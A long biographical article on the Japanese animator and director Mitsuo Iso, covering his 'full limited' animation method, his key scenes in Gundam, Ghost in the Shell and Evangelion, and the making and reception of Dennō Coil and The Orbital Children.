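# Mitsuo Iso: key animator and director of Dennō Coil and The Orbital Children

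## How anime is drawn, and Iso's "full limited" method

Mitsuo Iso (born 1966) is a Japanese animator, writer and director. Animators know him for a way of drawing movement that he calls "full limited". The wider public knows him for two science-fiction works he wrote and directed: *Dennō Coil* (2007), about children who wear augmented-reality glasses, and *The Orbital Children* (2022), about children in space and a superintelligent AI. He entered the industry in the mid-1980s in a junior role, filling the gaps between other people's drawings, a job that full limited eliminates.

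### Who draws what

Commercial anime is made to tight deadlines, so studios split the work on a scene among many people. A director draws the storyboard, which plans the episode shot by shot. For each shot, a key animator draws a layout, which sets the camera's view, the perspective of the background and the characters' positions, and often includes a rough version of the movement. Once the director has approved the layout, the key animator draws the key frames, which set the main poses and the timing, and fills in a timesheet, a chart of which drawing goes on which frame of film. An animation director corrects the key frames so that characters look the same from one shot to the next. In-betweeners clean up the lines and add the drawings between the key frames. After colouring, the compositing staff combine drawings, backgrounds and effects into the final image. Japanese credits still call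 this stage "photography" because it once meant photographing painted sheets of celluloid.

In-betweening also serves as an apprenticeship. A former Toei Animation artist recalled in Nintendo's *The Search for Greater Creativity* that newcomers spent about three years on clean-up and in-betweening before they began to draw movement themselves. The least experienced artists at a studio therefore often draw most of what the audience sees.

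### Eight drawings in a second

Film runs at 24 frames a second. An animator who works "on ones" makes a new drawing for every frame. On twos, each drawing stays on screen for two frames, so a second of film takes 12 drawings. Threes take 8 and fours take 6. Animators call anything with fewer drawings than twos limited animation, and Japanese television relies on it because it is cheap.

Suppose a robot brings its arm down in one second, on threes. The movement needs eight drawings, starting on frames 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22. Ordinarily, the key animator might draw the first (arm raised), the fifth (arm on its way) and the eighth (arm at the bottom), and leave the other five to an in-betweener. Iso draws all eight. The number of drawings is still that of limited animation, but one person has full control of them, hence the name. The online magazine Full Frontal also defines the method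 as having no in-betweener and making every drawing a key frame, in its notes to a 2022 interview with the animator Toshiyuki Inoue, a friend and colleague of Iso's. Some writers say instead that Iso does his own in-betweens, but either way he makes every drawing. A child making a flipbook also has to draw every picture, and Full Frontal's *Sakuga Espresso 3 Digimon* traces Iso's habit to the flipbooks from which he learned to animate as a child.

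The first gain is a sense of weight. If the in-betweener spaces the arm evenly, it moves at constant speed and looks weightless. A weight that falls from rest covers distance in proportion to the square of the time. By the fourth drawing, three sevenths of the way through the movement, an evenly spaced arm has covered 43 per cent of its path and a falling weight only 18 per cent. A key animator can indicate this spacing to an in-betweener with marks in the margin. It is much harder to indicate movements that do not lie between the keys, such as an armour plate that goes on rattling after the arm has stopped, or a shoulder that gives way slightly before the elbow does. Whoever draws these has to keep the whole movement in mind while making each drawing.

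Full limited also gave the animator more control over how a shot would look on screen. Normally, when an animator hands on three keys and a chart, the director can still lengthen a pause or shorten a gesture, and the in-betweener will fill whatever gap results. Iso reasoned that if he drew everything as key animation, the director would not modify his timesheet.

The method takes more of a scarce person's time, because the most skilled animator on the shot makes eight drawings instead of three. Iso saved some of that time on *Final Fantasy: Legend of the Crystals* (1994), an OVA (original video animation, released first on home video), for which he worked in Shanghai for four months. Inoue told Full Frontal that, as far as he knew, Iso drew only the rough keys there and Chinese staff drew the finished ones. This let Iso get through an unprecedented number of shots. Inoue added that some of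 them do not look like Iso's drawings at first glance, though he thinks the work is wonderful.

Accounts differ on the frame count. Animétudes' *The rise of realism* (2021), a long essay on a blog about animation history, describes Iso as working consistently on twos and threes, and gives "full 3s" as another name for the method. Fandom's *Mitsuo Iso*, a fan-written entry, lists threes and fours, and other descriptions mention a mixture of twos, threes and fours. Inoue would be the best person to settle the question, but when he talked about observation and expression in 2022, he gave no numbers. A mixture centred on threes would fit most of these accounts, and the writers may have had different shots in mind. The method is defined by who makes the drawings, so it doesn't depend on the frame count.

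### Robots with a skeleton

Iso's first jobs included in-betweens for *Mobile Suit Zeta Gundam* (1985), part of a long-running franchise about wars fought in giant piloted robots called mobile suits. He moved up to key animation on its sequel, *Gundam ZZ* (1986). He worked from a small studio, Zaendō, and took a good deal from an older animator, Atsushi Shigeta, who drew explosions as round, organic bubbles. He also modelled his work on that of Yoshinori Kanada, the most imitated animator of the period, who favoured strong poses, angular effects and stark shading. Animétudes describes the young Iso as just another Kanada-style animator, "without much originality at that", and its *Kanada, the first realist?* (2021) lists him among the later realists whom Kanada influenced.

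Iso's first large task was on the film *Char's Counterattack* (1988). He drew around 100 shots of a duel between two mobile suits and also served as an animation director, so the credits list him twice, once under his own name and once as Mikio Odagawa. According to Animétudes' *The animation of Char’s Counterattack* (2021), he supervised the effects with Hidetoshi Omori; other accounts describe the post as mechanical animation director. The same essay describes his motion as very good but not exceptional in a film full of good motion, and his drawings as more distinctive. In one shot, the hero gets an electric shock and Iso smears the outline of the character's face, a technique that became important later.

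Iso's breakthrough came a year later with the OVA *Mobile Suit Gundam 0080: War in the Pocket* (1989). Its first episode opens with an attack on an Arctic base, and Iso animated most of it. Until then, animators had mostly drawn mobile suits either as people in costume or as one solid mass. Iso reasoned that such a machine would have a chassis with armour hung on it, and drew the two separately. When a suit lands, its arm recoils and all the parts move at once in small arcs, so that the arm seems to tremble. He set the camera low so that the viewer looks far up at the machines, and he included details that a hurried animator leaves out, such as the air resistance on a missile as it launches or the way a blast lifts vehicles off the ground. The smoke looks almost solid. The round explosions still show some of Shigeta's influence, but fans and animators soon gave them the name "Iso explosion".

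Full Frontal dates the first use of full limited to this sequence. The method suited the subject because a detail like the trembling of an arm after impact disappears when someone else draws the frames between two poses.

Iso then tried the method on human characters in *Gosenzosama Banbanzai!* (1989), a theatrical comedy made as an OVA and directed by Mamoru Oshii. The animation director, Satoru Utsunomiya, had designed the characters to look like puppets, with exaggerated knees and ankles. The simple designs let Iso add as many small movements as he liked without having to keep dozens of mechanical parts consistent. Animétudes regards his scene in the fourth episode as the one that showed what full limited could do. Kanada had also reduced the difference between keys and in-betweens, but he did it to get from one striking pose to the next. In Iso's scene, the poses more or less disappear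 into a continuous flow.

### Ghibli, a spider and Asuka

Hayao Miyazaki personally recruited Iso to Studio Ghibli after seeing his work on the television film *Like the Clouds, Like the Wind* (1990). Iso stayed until 1992. For Isao Takahata's *Only Yesterday* (1991), in which a grown woman remembers her schooldays, he drew scenes from the heroine's childhood, including a game of dodgeball. With no machines or explosions, the scene's interest lies in whether the children's bodies seem to have the right weight for their age as they throw, duck and run. It is hard to say how much of the result is Iso's. Animétudes calls the film's detailed acting a small revolution, but gives much of the credit to a group of animators trained at another studio, Telecom. Iso also drew key animation for Miyazaki's *Porco Rosso* (1992) and for *Ocean Waves* (1993). Fellow animators tend not to choose scenes from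 his Ghibli years as their favourites, perhaps because the studio's strong house style makes any one animator's work harder to recognise.

In Oshii's *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), Iso drew the first half of the fight between the cyborg Motoko Kusanagi and a many-legged tank in a derelict museum. To work out how the tank would walk, he caught a live spider, put it in a beaker and spent a day watching how its legs moved and its centre of gravity shifted. The tank on screen accordingly shifts its weight from leg to leg rather than gliding. Iso also designed all the film's firearms. Oshii had assumed from his earlier work that he was a gun enthusiast, but Iso rather disliked guns and had to learn the basics.

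For the tank fight, Iso also got involved in other departments' work. He covered his layouts with explanations and requests for the background painters, and when that was not enough, he explained in person to the art director.

On *Neon Genesis Evangelion* (1995–96), Hideaki Anno's television series about teenagers who pilot giant living weapons, Iso contributed to the story as well as the animation. His best-known scene is in the film that followed, *The End of Evangelion* (1997), where the pilot Asuka, in her Unit-02, fights a group of mass-produced Evangelions alone. Iso drew large portions of the battle. He worked out each movement from its causes, such as the hardness of the ground or the weight of a weapon. The camera work was new, blurring and shaking as if an operator were running alongside. Iso later said he was thinking of the way a person's eyes move, not imitating a hand-held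 camera. When anime was still made on celluloid, he wrote such shakes out as a scale on paper for the camera staff to follow, and he later took over the compositing himself. Animétudes' *The purpose of realism in animation* (2020) cites the battle as a case where realism adds intensity to a climax. That seems right, because the fight is absurd on its face but the weight of the blows makes it frightening.

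### "We're all Iso's children"

Inoue, one of the most respected animators of the same generation, was the earliest witness to Iso's effect on his colleagues. Utsunomiya had invited him over in the middle of the night to see an advance copy of the first *Gosenzosama* episode, and also showed him the opening of *Gundam 0080*. "Some impressive new guy has appeared," Utsunomiya said, in what Inoue described to Full Frontal as a bitter tone. Inoue calls his own work conservative because he polished what he had learned from others, whereas Iso "pursued the essence of movement" by watching people and natural phenomena. Inoue also believes that Iso strongly influenced the early work of Shin'ya Ohira, another leading animator born in 1966. Ohira firmly denied this when Inoue asked him, but Inoue doesn't believe him and attributes the denial to rivalry.

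In a 2009 WEB Anime Style interview whose title includes the phrase "Mitsuo Iso shock", Takashi Hashimoto said the scenes startled animators so much that a collection of copies of Iso's key drawings went round the industry. Animators wanted to know how he had done it. His way of treating flying earth and rock as a coherent mass, and explosions as moving in three dimensions, became standard practice.

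A generation later, Ken'ichi Kutsuna, one of a group of animators with roots in digital and online animation, said that Iso's work had become the foundation of his own animation and that of Shingo Yamashita, who has directed openings for *Jujutsu Kaisen* and *Chainsaw Man*. In Full Frontal's *Interview with Kenichi Kutsuna* (2023), he described years of retracing Iso's scenes, "maybe you could call it copy-pasting", and said that the approach produces complex movement with comparatively little time and energy. He said that many digital animators now do the same, especially outside Japan, and added with a laugh that "we're all Iso's children at this point". He and Yamashita agreed that Iso had been thinking digitally while he still drew on paper. They may be right, since an animator working on a screen can play a movement back at once and has less reason to leave gaps for someone else to fill.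 But Kutsuna was speaking for one branch of the trade, and his own ideal is Utsunomiya rather than Iso. He tried to imitate Utsunomiya for years before giving up.

### How realistic is it?

Critics describe Iso's work as "realism", and some call it "ultra-realism" or "photorealistic". Inoue gave Full Frontal a more useful description by comparing him with the animator and director Hiroyuki Okiura. He said Okiura wants "accuracy without any lies", whereas Iso "would rather make a lot of lies" to get the expression he wants, and treats accuracy as secondary. The smeared outlines are one such lie. No real face looks like that, but a single frame of live-action film also blurs when something moves fast, and viewers accept both at full speed. Iso's scenes are realistic in how things behave, including their mass, their inertia and the order in which one event sets off another. He can distort the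 drawings heavily to achieve this.

Using more drawings does not guarantee realism either. Yasuomi Umetsu, another animator of the movement, worked almost entirely on ones and twos in his short film for the anthology *Robot Carnival* (1987), and admitted that he was not satisfied with the result. Animétudes finds the movement so regular that it becomes tedious. Iso used perhaps half as many drawings and placed them unevenly. But Ohira drew his battle in *Char's Counterattack* on ones, apart from the acting, and Animétudes considers it superb, so Iso's sparser timing is one of several solutions.

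Iso also joined a movement that others had started. Its central figure was Takashi Nakamura, the animation director of *Akira* (1988), who gave debris and bodies a new sense of volume and taught most of the group, including Inoue, Ohira and Utsunomiya. Iso did not work on *Akira*, and Animétudes suggests that his independence from Nakamura explains much of what sets him apart. Utsunomiya contributed simplified designs, shadows that follow the real light sources in a room and, it seems, the systematic use of smears, although Iso's electrocuted pilot from the year before makes it hard to say who came first. Shinji Hashimoto went further than Iso in *The Hakkenden* (1990–91) and abandoned the characters' proportions for the sake of flow. Older draughtsmen such as Yoshinobu Inano influenced them all. Iso had admired Inano's work under two names before he found out that they belonged to one man.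 Inoue guesses that Inano had realistic drawings but no equally new way of moving them, and that Iso developed his own method while trying to find one.

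## From animator to writer and director: Evangelion to Dennō Coil

Hideaki Anno took Iso on as an animator for *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, but Iso also wanted to write. After the first meeting he asked to see the script and storyboard, gave Anno his opinion of them, and then showed him a script of his own. When he asked what would happen in the second half of the series, he learned that Anno had decided little beyond the episode titles. Iso asked permission to work out a plot up to the last episode, and he says he faxed Anno ideas every day.

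### What Iso wrote for Evangelion

Episode 13 was Iso's first script to reach the screen. The giant robots play almost no part in it. The enemy is Ireul, which Fandom's *Episode 13* describes as millions of microscopic organisms forming a living computer circuit. Ireul infects the network at the pilots' headquarters and takes over two of the three supercomputers that control the base. It is trying to trigger the self-destruct, which all three computers must vote for, so the characters have to stop it before it takes the third. Iso's draft ran to more than twice the usual length. According to a passage of his 2023 book that Fandom quotes in translation, the screenwriter Akio Satsukawa recompiled it and Anno edited the result. All three share the credit. Iso found the ending a little disappointing, because Anno closed on an idea Iso had been saving for another episode.

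Apart from that script, the credits list Iso only as a key animator and as a design assistant on episodes 13 and 15, but he describes a much larger role. Iso (2023), in *磯光雄ANIMATION WORKS preproduction*, collected nearly 400 pages of proposals, memos, scripts and storyboards from his career, most of them previously unpublished. By this account, Anno used his storyline from the middle of the series up to episode 19, parts of his plots for two later episodes, and many smaller ideas and lines of dialogue. The scenes in *The End of Evangelion* in which Japanese troops fight the Evangelions also originated with him.

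The documents are good evidence of what Iso proposed but weaker evidence of what Anno took from him, since a director with several writers may hear similar ideas from more than one of them. Accounts disagree on whether one of the two later episodes is 21 or 22. EvaWiki's *Episode 22* lists Anno and Hiroshi Yamaguchi as that episode's writers, which is compatible with Iso's account because a script credit does not usually cover everyone who suggested a plot turn. Some support comes from Yūichirō Oguro, an editor who described Iso's wider contribution in 2006 as part of a long series of commentaries on *Evangelion*. But Oguro also planned the 2023 book, so he is not an entirely independent witness.

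Anno turned down Iso's plan for the ending. In it, twelve of the enemy "Angels" descend on the headquarters, and the hero, Shinji, dives inside an Evangelion to bring back Asuka, who has lost her body and merged with the machine. Iso reused part of this idea a decade later in the last episode of *Dennō Coil*, where one girl goes to retrieve another whose mind has left her body.

### Learning to finish a shot

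With full limited, Iso controlled the drawings but not what later departments did with them. He took up compositing so that he could complete a scene himself.

His chance came with *Blood: The Last Vampire* (2000), a film about a girl who hunts monsters at an American air base in Japan. It was one of the works that began Japanese animation's shift to digital production. The studio, Production I.G, had installed computers that let key animators add effects to their own drawings, which had previously been the camera staff's job. Iso approached the director, Hiroyuki Kitakubo, and agreed to animate on the condition that he also handle the visual effects and compositing for his shots. He taught himself the compositing program After Effects and used it to finish his part of the climactic action.

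He found it harder to share control of a story. Around the same time, he spent about six months developing a project called *Furi Chiru* with Kazuya Tsurumaki, the director of the OVA *FLCL* (2000). Tsurumaki supplied the terminology and the characters' names, but the project went no further because Iso came up with most of the setting and plot. Some of his ideas survived in *FLCL*, for which he drew key animation. He tended to turn other directors' work into his own, which is awkward for a member of their staff, though it may be useful for a writer.

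Iso found a way round the problem on *RahXephon* (2002), a television series about a boy and a giant robot. He worked on it throughout, retouching drawings and backgrounds with effects and computer graphics. He also prepared sample images to show the compositing studio what each episode's director wanted. He had joined on condition that he could make one whole episode himself. For this episode, number 15, "The Children's Night", he wrote the script and, for the first time, drew the storyboard and directed. He also drew some of the key animation and some in-betweens, and did part of the compositing. He compared the process to making a short film, and fans call the result "the Iso episode".

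### Seven years to broadcast

Iso had drawn up a proposal for *Dennō Coil* by about 2000, so the project was already under way when he directed that episode. The producers Sanae Mitsugi, of the publisher Tokuma Shoten, and Masao Maruyama, of the studio Madhouse, brought it to the screen. Madhouse first announced it as a film in February 2006. By January 2007 it had become a television series, and its 26 episodes ran on NHK's educational channel from 12 May to 1 December 2007, with a break for most of August.

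The story went through about 30 drafts. Iso writes as many versions of a plot as he can and compares them, to find turns he had not thought of and to check whether he would enjoy the story as a viewer. In an undated interview with CollectionDX, he named Shinichi Hoshi, a science-fiction writer famous for very short stories, as an influence on *Dennō Coil* and other works. He admired Hoshi for going beyond the limits of the genre. He added that a story could also start from a snatch of music or the memory of a back alley he once walked through; *Dennō Coil* has many back alleys.

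Iso is credited as a writer on all 26 episodes of Dennō Coil, but he shares 12 of those credits with other writers, including every episode from the fifteenth to the twenty-fifth. Profiles often omit this and describe him as having written every episode. He drew the storyboards for five episodes and for the opening and ending sequences, and key animation for four episodes. Other people directed the individual episodes under him, but he supervised or produced digital effects throughout and composited the finale. He took on far more than most television directors do, though he did not have the complete control he had over "The Children's Night". As a director he put more effort into dialogue and plot than into movement, and deliberately did not try to make everything move as richly as his own scenes.

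### A second city on top of the first

Dennō Coil is set in 2026, eleven years after computer glasses came into general use. The glasses are always online and lay virtual objects over what the wearer sees. A child wearing them can see and hear a virtual dog on the pavement but cannot touch it, and someone without glasses sees only the pavement. The glasses have also replaced the telephone and the personal computer. The wearer answers calls with a hand gesture and types on a virtual keyboard in the air.

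The heroine, Yasako, moves to Daikoku just before her last summer at primary school. Daikoku is a fictional provincial city full of old shrines and temples, with some of the most advanced virtual infrastructure in Japan. Virtual objects exist in a layer that matches the city's real streets. A company called Megamass supplies the layer, and the city hall manages it. The layer also guides self-driving cars, so even people who never wear glasses rely on it.

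Parts of the city still run an early, unstable version of the layer. In this "obsolete space" children find fog, strange black creatures and gems. The creatures, which they call "illegals", are a kind of computer virus that has grown large, and they can live only in obsolete space or inside a virtual pet. The gems, called "metabugs", are errors that have solidified. Most are useless, but a skilled programmer can turn some into paper charms that act on virtual things. Yasako's grandmother makes these charms at a shop modelled on the old-fashioned Japanese sweet shop, where the children use metabugs as money.

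To get rid of obsolete space, the city hall sends out Searchmaton, a large program with a smiling face and a cute catchphrase that repairs damaged space and deletes anything illegal. Searchmaton is powerful and inflexible, and it will also delete a legal pet that has strayed into obsolete space. The children's best defence is its limited jurisdiction. Searchmaton works for the postal authorities and has no authority over houses or schools. It can't pass through the gate of a shrine either, because shrines come under the cultural affairs office, not because they are holy. Later in the series, Megamass deploys a new model that can enter shrines and schools, and the children lose most of their hiding places.

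Episode 13, "The Last Plesiosaur", shows how much plot Iso can get out of these rules. Denpa, a bullied schoolboy, has been raising a gentle illegal in the form of a plesiosaur. It has been safe in a patch of obsolete space, but he learns that the patch is due for reconstruction, which will replace the old space with new. Illegals can't survive in up-to-date space, so the animal can neither stay nor go home with him. He and his friends have to lead it across the city to another old patch, while the lonely animal keeps looking for others of its kind. The episode needs no villain because the danger comes from ordinary city maintenance, and a viewer who has followed the first twelve episodes can work out that danger before the characters explain it.

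The episode before it is a comedy on the same principle. Microscopic illegals settle on the children's faces like whiskers and develop a civilisation. Yasako, who can talk to hers through a device her grandmother built, becomes their god and fails to keep them from nuclear war. Iso wrote and storyboarded the episode and drew some of the key animation. The illegals recall Ireul, the enemy he had devised for *Evangelion*, which is also a colony of tiny organisms that evolves inside a computer system.

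### The dog that nobody can touch

The plot of the second half of the series depends on a more serious rule, that a child's virtual body can separate from the physical one in certain conditions. The child then loses consciousness, and anyone wearing the glasses sees a black silhouette with the words "NO DATA" on it. This separation is the "coil" of the title. The virtual body goes to a place that children call "the other side" in their rumours, which turns out to be an abandoned medical space built by Coils, the bankrupt company that invented the glasses. Megamass took over the business and covered up what had gone wrong.

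Two of the children want to go there. One is Haraken, a classmate whose friend Kanna was killed by a self-driving car the year before, after the two had quarrelled. He suspects that some part of her still exists on the other side. The other is Isako, a gifted and hostile hacker who is looking for her brother. The things they find there are made of memories, and the longer the children pursue them, the greater the risk that they will not wake up.

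Densuke, Yasako's virtual dog, gently raises the same question of whether a virtual thing can be worth caring about. Her grandfather, who worked on medical uses of the technology, left him to her. In the first episode he falls into a patch of obsolete space, and Yasako hires a young detective, Fumie, to get him back. He becomes ill and needs treatment, and later helps bring Yasako's little sister back from the other side. He behaves like a dog, but Yasako has never felt his fur. In a March 2007 interview with the magazine *Animage*, Iso connected this to the series' main theme, the distance between its characters. "There will always be a distance between people," he said, and compared the way to another person's heart to a long, narrow, winding road in an old town.

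On this view, Yasako's relationship with Densuke is an extreme case of something ordinary. She can't touch her dog, and she can't directly know what Isako is feeling either, but she cares about both of them. In episode 24, after the technology has put Isako in a coma, parents take away the children's glasses. They have good reason, since children have been hurt, but this also takes away the pets, and Yasako is still attached to Densuke when she can no longer see him.

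Haraken and Isako provide the strongest argument for the parents' view, since their attachments to what they see on the other side nearly kill them, and Iso does not dismiss it. Yasako's attachment to Densuke seems different because he gives her a reason to look after someone in the present, whereas the other side offers the return of someone who is gone. The series is better at showing that feelings for a virtual thing are real than at settling whether the thing itself is real. It leaves open whether Densuke feels anything, and the narration that opens the last episode only reports a rumour that virtual pets go to live somewhere else after they die.

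In *I fantasized about 2036 through the perspective of animation*, an essay for the office-equipment maker Ricoh, Iso (2015) later traced the word "animation" to the Latin for "soul" and defined it as giving life to something inert. That definition fits the dog Densuke well. A viewer who worries about Densuke is in much the same position as Yasako, since all the characters are moving pictures that the viewer can't touch.

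### Reception

*Dennō Coil* won an Excellence Award, the level below the Grand Prize, at the Japan Media Arts Festival in 2007. In 2008 it won a Tokyo Anime Award in the television category and Japan's two main science fiction prizes, the Nihon SF Taisho and the Seiun Award. Professional science fiction writers run the Nihon SF Taisho, which usually goes to books, while fans at the national science fiction convention vote on the Seiun Award. This was Iso's first series as director, and the two prizes suggest that people who knew the genre well valued its ideas as well as its animation.

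The series was slow to find viewers abroad. An Australian distributor released it in 2011, and North America had no disc release until 2016. The critic Mike Toole put it among the ten most overlooked anime of the 2000s. In *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, Jonathan Clements partly blamed a slump in the anime industry at the time of its release. Netflix added the series in January 2022 to promote *The Orbital Children*. That prompted Lemus and Jones to revisit the first half in *Did Den-noh Coil Predict the Future?* (2022), where they called the series long underrated.

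Its density is probably also to blame. A newcomer has to distinguish metabugs, metatags and the rarer "kirabugs", as well as two companies and two kinds of space, and much of this information comes from rumours that may be false. The pace is also uneven. Three largely self-contained stories and a recap fill episodes 11 to 14, just when the mystery of the other side has taken hold. Episode 22 then reveals that several of the strangest things in the series are remnants of one failed experiment. Bradley Meek of THEM Anime Reviews, who gave the series five stars out of five, also called the plot a very complex puzzle but found it rewarding to wait for the pieces to come together. The self-contained episodes teach the rules on which the later ones depend, but a viewer who gives up halfway will not find that out.

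### Influence on augmented reality

Japanese press profiles credit *Dennō Coil* with a profound influence on engineers and artists who work on augmented and virtual reality. The newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* predicted this influence, comparing the series to Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, which influenced the online world Second Life. Writers often make such claims but rarely name an engineer or a product.

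The best-documented early case is a 2008 discussion at GLOCOM, a research centre of the International University of Japan. Its Virtual World Institute used the series to consider what infrastructure such a society would need and who would run it. The virtual world in *Dennō Coil* is embedded in the real one, whereas most talk of virtual worlds at the time, when Second Life was at its height, assumed a separate place where people could do as they liked, as in *Snow Crash*. The GLOCOM researchers suggested that services built on the *Dennō Coil* model could appeal to more people than online games did. The 2016 game *Pokémon Go*, in which players walk through real streets to catch virtual creatures, supported their suggestion.

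John Hanke, whose company Niantic made *Pokémon Go*, is a fan of *Dennō Coil*, but this is weak evidence of the series' influence, even though people often cite it. VRROOM's *Pokémon Go Creator's Big Plans For AR Gaming* reports that, in a talk on how science fiction inspires technology, Hanke named William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* as his favourite book and said he had read it at the start of his career. He had also led the company whose software became Google Earth, years before Iso's series aired. He could have come up with a game played on a map of the real world without Iso's help, and enjoyed the series because it matched what he was already doing.

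There is clearer evidence that the industry took an interest in Iso himself. Ricoh invited him to imagine the office of 2036 in a series of essays and conversations, and in 2021 he became a judge for the NEWVIEW Awards, a competition for works in augmented and virtual reality. Dennō Coil has a mixed record as a forecast. Self-driving cars and virtual currencies are now familiar, but most children in 2026, the year in which the show is set, do not wear augmented-reality glasses.

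## The years after Dennō Coil and the making of The Orbital Children

Iso's second series as director, *The Orbital Children*, came out in January 2022, nearly fifteen years after *Dennō Coil* began. By 2016 he had fourteen projects to show a colleague, but wholly original stories for young people are hard to fund in Japan. *The Orbital Children* took eight years, including about five years of script meetings, and changed studios during that time.

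### Last drawings for other directors

Iso still occasionally drew for other people's films, including *Giovanni's Island* (2014), a Production I.G film about children on an island under Soviet occupation. Fuminori Honda, who worked on it, told Full Frontal in 2023 that he and the producer, Yoshiki Sakurai, had to ask Iso three times. Iso agreed to do a single shot, 16 seconds of Russian soldiers drinking and singing a folk song. Honda later founded the studio that made *The Orbital Children*.

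In 2017 Iso drew key animation for the film *Napping Princess* and for two shorter works released online, *Children of Ether* and *Blade Runner Black Out 2022*. He then stopped working as a key animator, and told CollectionDX that after about thirty years he had retired only from "the animator part" of his work. He said talented newcomers could take over the key animation while he concentrated on directing, though he still wanted to contribute to the art of anything he directed. He wanted to give up working as an animator under other directors, which he called "quite a lot of work".

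The interview is undated, but SentaiSeiya (2018), a contributor to the site, posted it on 1 July 2018. The first question was why he had retired so early, so his retirement was already known. Given his credits from the year before, he probably stopped in 2017 or the first half of 2018.

By then he had two projects of his own, which he presented in 2016 in a series in an anime magazine. They were *The Orbital Children* and *Les Pirates de la Réunion*, a film named after the French island in the Indian Ocean, about pirates and dodos. That July, at the Japan Expo festival in France, Iso and the French studio Yapiko Animation announced they would make the pirate film together. Yapiko was a natural partner. Its owner, Eddie Mehong, told Drifa Benseghir in *Bridging animation industries across the globe* that he had started the company with two friends in France and then opened a Japanese branch,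 which brought together artists from both continents.

Iso told CollectionDX that such collaborations were rare opportunities he would like to keep pursuing, especially if he could maintain a Japanese style, though he expected differences of opinion to get in the way at times. *Les Pirates de la Réunion* went on hold simply because *The Orbital Children* was further ahead, and remains suspended.

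### From the last fifty children to a space hotel

Iso had been discussing his next work for several years with Tomohiko Iwase, a producer at Avex Pictures, when he saw *Gravity* (2013), in which flying debris strands an astronaut in orbit. The film uses more or less present-day hardware, and Iso concluded that a story set in space no longer had to be science fiction. He started writing a proposal at the beginning of 2014.

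He also said, in a Netflix interview reported by We Got This Covered, that young people had grown tired of space and the industry had eventually stopped making anime about it. He added that the people who go to space are mostly professionals. The characters who go there in *The Orbital Children* are schoolchildren. Iwase knew how hard it would be to finance such a story in Japan, but he believed there was still demand for it abroad and decided to make it for a worldwide audience.

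In 2016 Iso approached Kenichi Yoshida, the character designer of *Eureka Seven*. They had known each other since Ghibli, where Yoshida and another trainee once arrived before their colleagues, looked over the desks, and were shocked by how good Iso's sketches were. Iso had tried to recruit him for *Dennō Coil* years earlier, but Yoshida was busy and joined as a key animator only near the end, when the series was in trouble. This time Iso presented his fourteen projects, and Yoshida immediately chose the one about space. In Full Frontal's *The god of anime designs* (2023), he explained that people seemed to have decided that living in space was impossible, which nobody could know without trying. He thought it was too late for adults, but children might still want to go. Yoshida had little to do with writing the scenario, but Iso watched his reactions and used them to settle many points, including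 the characters' roles.

In the bleak first plot, a comet hits the Earth and the only survivors are 50 children on a school trip to a space station, who eventually emigrate to the Moon. The main characters were Tōya, who is still the hero of the finished series, and Nasa, a girl of the same age. Iso came to see this as a twentieth-century story. So many people had already made dystopian science fiction that he thought it was time to imagine a bright future. He went through about 100 drafts, compared with about 30 for *Dennō Coil*.

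He also tried the story out on younger people. Ilya Kuvshinov, a Russian illustrator who worked at the studio Signal.MD in 2017 and 2018, told Full Frontal that Iso had a small room there and would come out to show sketches and ask what everyone thought. Iso wanted to know how Kuvshinov's generation felt about leaving Earth, and what a foreigner would think about the question. Kuvshinov, who had himself moved abroad, understood Iso to be comparing people who are comfortable in Japan and see no reason to live anywhere else with a humanity that feels the same about Earth.

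In the finished version, the year is 2045 and the comet is heading for Anshin, a Japanese space hotel orbiting 350 kilometres up. Tōya and his friend Konoha, both 14 and born on the Moon, live there while physical therapy prepares them for Earth's gravity. Three children arrive from Earth on a sponsored visit: Taiyō, a junior United Nations official who hunts illegal hackers like Tōya; Mina, who dislikes space and wants 100 million followers; and her brother Hiroshi, who loves space. Nasa is now a 21-year-old nurse who can't stand children. When fragments of the comet strike, the station loses its communications and begins to leak air, and the children have to cross it in cheap plastic pressure suits not designed for use outside.

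Iso kept the comet, the station and the stranded children, but changed why people live in space. In the first plot, the children live there because the Earth is dead and they have nowhere else to go. In the second, the Earth still exists, although a superintelligent AI on the comet endangers it, and by the end people have started to leave by choice. This answers Yoshida's question about why anyone should go to space better than the first plot does, because the survivors in that version don't need to be persuaded.

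### A studio founded to finish the series

Iso announced *The Orbital Children* in May 2018 with Signal.MD, a subsidiary of Production I.G, as the studio. Production there later stopped. Honda, who had been at Signal.MD since it opened in 2015, left and went into personal debt to set up a company, Production +h, which took over the series.

Honda says he had no plans for a studio before March 2020. Avex Pictures had been working hard to sell the series before it was made. Once Avex had a deal and Honda had met various conditions, he founded the company, and from April he pitched the project in earnest. He does not name the buyer, but it was probably Netflix, which announced in November 2021 that it had acquired the worldwide rights. Avex, Asmik Ace and others invested, and full production began in 2020. Iwase's bet on a foreign audience therefore seems to have been necessary, though it is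 hard to know whether a more patient Japanese backer would have come forward.

### How Iso directed

Iso worked on almost everything except the sound. He wrote the script, drew storyboards, checked key drawings, made computer graphics and effects, and did the compositing. He also drew some key animation, an exception he had made for his own works. He even repeatedly discussed the soundtrack with its composer, Rei Ishizuka, who spent more than three years on it.

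Iso began with ideas rather than a plot. He asked the project's scientific advisers about each idea, then decided whether to keep it. He respected the basic rules of physics but put fun ahead of realism. He then arranged the story to make the most of the ideas he kept.

The space suits went through a similar process. Yoshida wanted them to look unlike real suits and unlike those in *2001* or *Gundam*. Iso sent back early versions because they still felt "a bit like Gundam" or were too serious. Yoshida's final design was close to the parka he wore to work, with a life-support system added. Partway through, Iso noticed that the gloves on SpaceX's suits zip off, and they added that too, since an astronaut who takes off a glove needs somewhere to put it.

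Iso worked on the storyboards for all six episodes and is the only storyboard artist credited on the first and last. He shared the second with Kuvshinov, who had never storyboarded a full episode. In long meetings, Iso read out the script, explained each scene and drew as he talked, leaving Kuvshinov with more than twenty pages of sketches. Nobody had fixed the layout of the station yet, so Kuvshinov designed parts of it while he worked out how people would run through it. After several months he had a storyboard of nearly 45 minutes for an episode meant to last 20. Iso then spent months redrawing it. Kuvshinov thought he had wasted everyone's time until he read the Blu-ray booklet, in which Iso thanked him for not running away from a gruelling task.

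Kuvshinov says that design, storyboarding and animation all happened at the same time, and that characters' names, clothes and robots changed along the way. This would be expensive at a large studio, because each change can undo finished work in another department. Honda liked it. He had wanted a company where creators could try such things, and he thought it worked very well to have the director talk directly to the whole staff.

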